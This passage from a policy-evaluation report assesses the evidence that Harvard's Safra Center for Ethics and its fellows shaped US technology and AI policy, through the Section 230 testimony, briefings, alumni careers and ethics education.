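California has passed a law that resembles one of the roadmap's proposals. It is intended to keep Engaged California running, which the Ash Center describes as the nation's first state-run program of public deliberation. The roadmap had recommended public money for digital tools that help citizens take part in government, and mentioned Pol.is, software that looks for points of agreement among thousands of written comments. But that example came from Taiwan, where officials had already used Pol.is, and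 Californians could have learned of it from there too. In its notice about the law, the Ash Center doesn't claim that the roadmap played any part.

### Advice for company boards

Since the network left, the center's own writing on AI has come from a small team called Business AI Ethics. Its leader, Jeffrey Saviano, commented on drafts of the 2023 paper on decentralized technologies. In *A New Academic Year for Business AI Ethics* (October 2025), Saviano, Kalniņa and colleagues announced that Saviano was writing a book, *The Boundaries of Tolerance*, which Wiley planned to publish in the spring or summer of 2026. The book develops the team's framework for governing AI, which the team had also taught to directors of healthcare organizations.

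The team's blog, the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *AI Ethics for Business Leaders*, has 19 posts, with none between July 2024 and October 2025. A November 2025 post explains to businesses what the Trump administration's AI Action Plan means for them, so here federal policy influenced the center's work. Two posts from February 2026 come closer to public policy. One announces an article by the team on US AI policy and law, and the other is about protecting democracy.

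The center reasonably hopes that good practice on boards will prepare the way for regulation. Regulators sometimes write an industry practice into their rules because companies have shown that it works. But crediting the center would require evidence that a company adopted its framework and that a regulator then copied the company. Saviano and colleagues mention conversations with boards, executives and policymakers, but don't name a company or regulator that has used the framework.

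## Former fellows, testimony and meetings with officials

Fellows and associates of the center have briefed a White House office, joined groups that write AI standards and testified before Congress. Such contacts can give a center influence over policy even when officials ignore its papers. They are easier to document than the influence of a white paper but harder to credit to the center, because it chooses people who might well have had the same opportunities without it.

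### Briefings and working groups

The clearest contact on AI between a fellow and the federal government was a talk in April 2024. Chad Lee-Stronach, a philosopher at Northeastern University, was a joint fellow of the Safra Center and Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society in the 2023-24 academic year. According to the Safra Center, he presented his paper "What (If Anything) Is Algorithmic Justice?" to the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the Executive Office of the President. The paper was about the moral questions that arise when public and private institutions use machine learning to make decisions.

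Lee-Stronach's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) gives the month of the talk and lists it as an invited presentation. An invitation is better evidence of access than a public comment. But the center's report and the CV probably both rely on Lee-Stronach's own account, and neither describes what the officials did afterwards. His November 2025 publication list doesn't include the paper, so anyone who missed the talk would have had trouble finding the argument.

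The April talk also came too late to shape the White House budget office's main rules on how agencies should use AI, which were issued on March 28. President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025). The talk therefore had about nine months to affect the original team's work, and there is no sign that it did.

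There is less evidence that Mason Marks influenced policy. Marks, a law professor at Gonzaga University, was a fellow in 2020-21 and wrote about companies that use AI to infer people's health from other data. The Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics reported that he served on "several working groups" developing standards for regulating AI, but named neither the groups nor the standards. Government agencies, professional societies and private standards bodies all run such groups, which produce anything from binding rules to advice that has no effect. The center also wrote that his scholarship "helped shape state and national conversations" on health law and technology. It cited 27 symposia and other events, along with press coverage, which show that his work received attention but not that it changed policy.

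Linda Eggert, a philosopher and a fellow in the same year, took part in a workshop on responsible AI in defense. An Oxford research center held it for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body of the British government. In this case the center did name the government body, but a British workshop isn't evidence of influence on US policy.

The center's closest dealings with federal officials were about immigration, not technology. The center says people in its Impact Initiative met with the Department of Homeland Security and trained federal immigration judges and Justice Department lawyers.

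### Stanger's testimony on Section 230

The best-documented contact with Congress is more closely tied to the Ash Center than to the Safra Center. On April 11, 2024, Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, testified to a House subcommittee about Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The title page of *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Stanger, 2024) lists only her Middlebury post, as does the House Energy and Commerce Committee's memo for the hearing (2024). Her biography also mentions that she directed the GETTING-Plurality network with Allen and was a senior fellow at the Ash Center, but it doesn't mention the Safra Center, which the network had left the year before.

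Stanger asked Congress to repeal the 26 words of Section 230 that stop courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else provides. She argued that social media companies depended on advertising because their services were free, so they designed their algorithms to hold people's attention. The algorithms spread anger because it holds attention well, she said, and Section 230 protected the companies when this did harm. She thought reforming the law might have been enough before generative AI, which could now automate disinformation. She also expected repeal to benefit AI developers, since models learn from what people write and a healthier public conversation would give them better data.

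Stanger believes repeal would make content moderation "vastly simpler". Companies would need only to uphold the First Amendment, and the courts would work out what that meant online.

Techdirt's *Congressional Testimony On Section 230 Was So Wrong*, a furious response from a technology news site that supports the law, objected that private companies cannot "uphold" the First Amendment because it restricts the government. It argued that without the law, companies would be treated as distributors, which are liable only for unlawful material they know about. A company could then either avoid looking at what people posted or delete anything that might lead to a lawsuit. Large companies such as Meta could afford the lawsuits, the article added, but their small competitors could not.

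These objections are strong, and Stanger only partly anticipated them. She wrote that a repeal should include an orderly way to settle disputes and should expect platforms to make reasonable efforts, not to be perfect. This would help small companies but require much more than deleting 26 words. Techdirt also pointed out that she had mislabeled Bluesky and Mastodon, which are decentralized social networks, as "decentralized autonomous organizations", groups that run partly on software rules. The center's own 2023 paper on decentralized technologies had covered both topics.

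A few weeks later, in May, the committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, circulated a draft bill resembling Stanger's proposal. It would end Section 230 at the end of 2025. Stanger had written in her testimony that the law should have had a sunset clause from the beginning.

But the two sponsors had made up their minds before she spoke. At the April hearing, Rodgers called the law "long overdue for meaningful updates" and Pallone said that Congress had to act now (Miller, 2024, *Transcript*). Rodgers had already led a reform proposal in the previous Congress. All three witnesses were critics of the law, and Techdirt complained that the committee had invited nobody to defend it. The committee probably invited Stanger because she already agreed with its leaders that the law had failed. She was also a familiar choice, since according to her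 biography she has been called to testify before Congress six times, by both parties.

The draft also had a different purpose from Stanger's proposal. Pallone (2024), in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr*, said that a sunset would give Congress time to discuss "what concepts are worth keeping". *Legislative Proposal to Sunset Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2024), by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, lists three witnesses at the hearing on the draft, and Stanger was not among them.

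She later returned to the subject in *Sunset and Renew*, an Allen Lab commentary written with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. They welcomed the draft but claimed no credit for it. They now thought that repeal alone was not enough and wanted a new law to protect what people post while making companies answer for what their algorithms amplify. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had made much the same distinction at the April hearing before Stanger spoke, so the influence between Stanger and Congress may have been mutual.

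Congress did not pass the draft. Senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in late 2025 that would end Section 230 after two years. By March 2026 it had not reached a committee vote, and senators at a hearing that month mostly stopped short of supporting full repeal, according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026). The courts have done more to change the law. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not protect companies from being sued, according to Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230 stories*. Stanger had access to Congress, but nothing shows that a government measure drew on her testimony.

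### What former fellows did next

Among known former fellows, the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz took part in the biggest technology policy fight. He was a fellow in 2010-11 at the center's research lab on institutional corruption, which Lawrence Lessig directed. In 2010 he helped start Demand Progress, which campaigned against an online piracy bill and then its successors, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act. These two bills would have allowed court orders to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark in protest on January 18, 2012, and congressional leaders shelved both bills within days.

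Swartz was an important organizer of that campaign, but large technology companies and many other groups also opposed the bills. The center's part in his work is doubtful, and Swartz seems to have influenced Lessig, its director, at least as much as Lessig influenced him. The two had known each other since Swartz was a teenager, when he worked on the software behind Creative Commons, Lessig's project for sharing copyrighted work. Lessig has also credited Swartz with persuading him to turn from copyright to political corruption, the subject he later brought to the center.

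Josh Simons, a political theorist who held a fellowship at the center while at Harvard, published *Algorithms for the People*, a book on democracy and AI, in 2023. He was elected to the British Parliament for the Labour Party in 2024 and became a junior minister in the Cabinet Office in September 2025. His career shows that someone from the center can reach a position with some power over technology policy. But he had advised Labour in Parliament before his academic career, and as a British minister he was not in a position to affect US policy.

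Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, were members of the GETTING-Plurality network, which is a looser connection than a fellowship, although Siddarth was also lead author of *How AI Fails Us*. Their organization looks for ways to give the public a say in how companies and governments develop AI. In 2023, the British government named it as a partner of its new AI safety taskforce.

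None of these people held a federal or state AI post in the United States. The center has had about 900 fellows since 1986, so others may have held one, but that would not show whether the center influenced policy. It selects accomplished people, some of whom might have entered government without the fellowship.

Several of the center's successful alumni had begun their public careers or research before they arrived. Iván Petrella, who studied AI and democracy at the center in 2020-21, had spent the previous decade in Argentine politics, including as a Buenos Aires legislator and a member of the president's speechwriting team. Mark Wolf was a senior federal judge when he was a visiting fellow in 2023-24. Michael Rain, also a fellow that year, studied private messaging among immigrants. In its report, the center credits his research with changes at Meta to reduce COVID-19 misinformation on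 WhatsApp, but he had started the project on an earlier fellowship at Stanford.

Nobody knows what share of the center's fellows would have gone on to make technology policy without its help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share was 2 percent, or 18 of 900 fellows, and that the fellowship raised it to 3 percent, or 27. The center could then publish a list of 27 names, but it would have made the difference for only nine of them, and the list would not show which nine.

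The best way to estimate the fellowship's influence would be to follow both the fellows and the applicants whom the center almost accepted. The two groups would have had similar prospects, so a lasting difference between them would be evidence that the fellowship mattered. For a single official, a fellowship listed on a CV proves only that the person had contact with the center. Convincing evidence would be a bill or memo that changed after the fellowship, together with the fellow's own explanation of which argument or colleague at the center prompted the change.

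### The directors' forum and later AI events

The center's main recent meeting on AI governance was the Directors' AI Ethics Forum, which its Business AI Ethics team held at Harvard Business School in June 2024. The Harvard Gazette's *Corporate directors weigh AI ethics at first-of-its-kind forum* reports that leaders from business, government and nonprofits took part. Its photo caption mentions only the "corporate, business, and nonprofit sectors", and the article doesn't name any official. Someone from government may have attended, but the article is too vague to count as evidence of access to officials.

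The speakers the Gazette names came from universities and the accounting firm EY. Nien-hê Hsieh of Harvard Business School and Jeffrey Saviano of EY opened by discussing how quickly companies were adopting AI, and Julian De Freitas, also of the business school, discussed its use in managing brands. William Fisher of Harvard Law School explained to the directors the patchwork of existing rules in the United States, the European Union and China. Cansu Canca of Northeastern University offered advice on combining ethics with innovation.

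GETTING-Plurality co-sponsored the forum a year after leaving the center, and people from the two groups have continued to work together. In April 2026 the center announced a study of whether people should trust AI with ethical questions, by Sarah Hubbard, who co-wrote the AI roadmap; David Kidd, the center's assessment scientist; and Andrei Stupu.

There is no evidence that officials took part in the center's later AI events. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *News & Events* page has a short notice of a 2026 panel on how AI affects social interactions, but the notice does not indicate whether officials attended. The page also has an interview with the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen about regulating AI in healthcare. According to the page, the Business AI Ethics team's article on US AI policy appeared in a Latvian legal journal, which was unlikely to reach American officials.

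### Education as the main route

In her farewell letter in the 2022-23 annual report, Allen wrote that the center's most significant work was to make sure that "ethical reasoning and instruction permeate our educational system, generation after generation". She also wrote that an ethics center's ultimate goal should be to make itself obsolete. On this view, teaching thousands of students who later design software, run companies or write laws matters more than publishing a white paper.

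Allen's main example from technology was Embedded EthiCS. Its students consider the social effects of a technology in the same computer science course that teaches them to build it, without having to choose a separate ethics class. She wrote that universities "all over the country" had copied the program. If so, it has spread further than most of the center's policy proposals, though among universities rather than governments.

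Evaluations of this kind of teaching are encouraging but limited. Researchers at Northeastern University studied the university's ethics modules in computer science courses and reported in 2023 that students left feeling better prepared for ethical problems at work. That is a reasonable first result for a short module, but it doesn't show that graduates behave differently years later when an employer wants to release a product quickly, much less that any of them changed a law.

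The Scientific Citizenship Initiative, another project that the center supported, had a more direct route to government. It placed scientists in internships in the Massachusetts State House, where they could explain technical questions to the people drafting state laws. This gave them more sustained access than a single talk would. However, Allen's letter doesn't mention how many interns there were, which legislators they worked for or whether they worked on technology bills. A bill analysis by an intern, or a legislator's account of how one had helped, would make it possible to check whether legislators adopted the interns' ideas.

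The center has produced better evidence for its civics teaching than for its technology work. It reported that the Massachusetts education department had given its eighth-grade civics curriculum the highest rating of any comprehensive resource for that grade. It also reported partnerships with more than 30 local education agencies. The claim about the rating is easy to check, as is the one about the center's pandemic materials for schools. The center has not yet named a law or agency decision on technology that its students or interns helped to shape.
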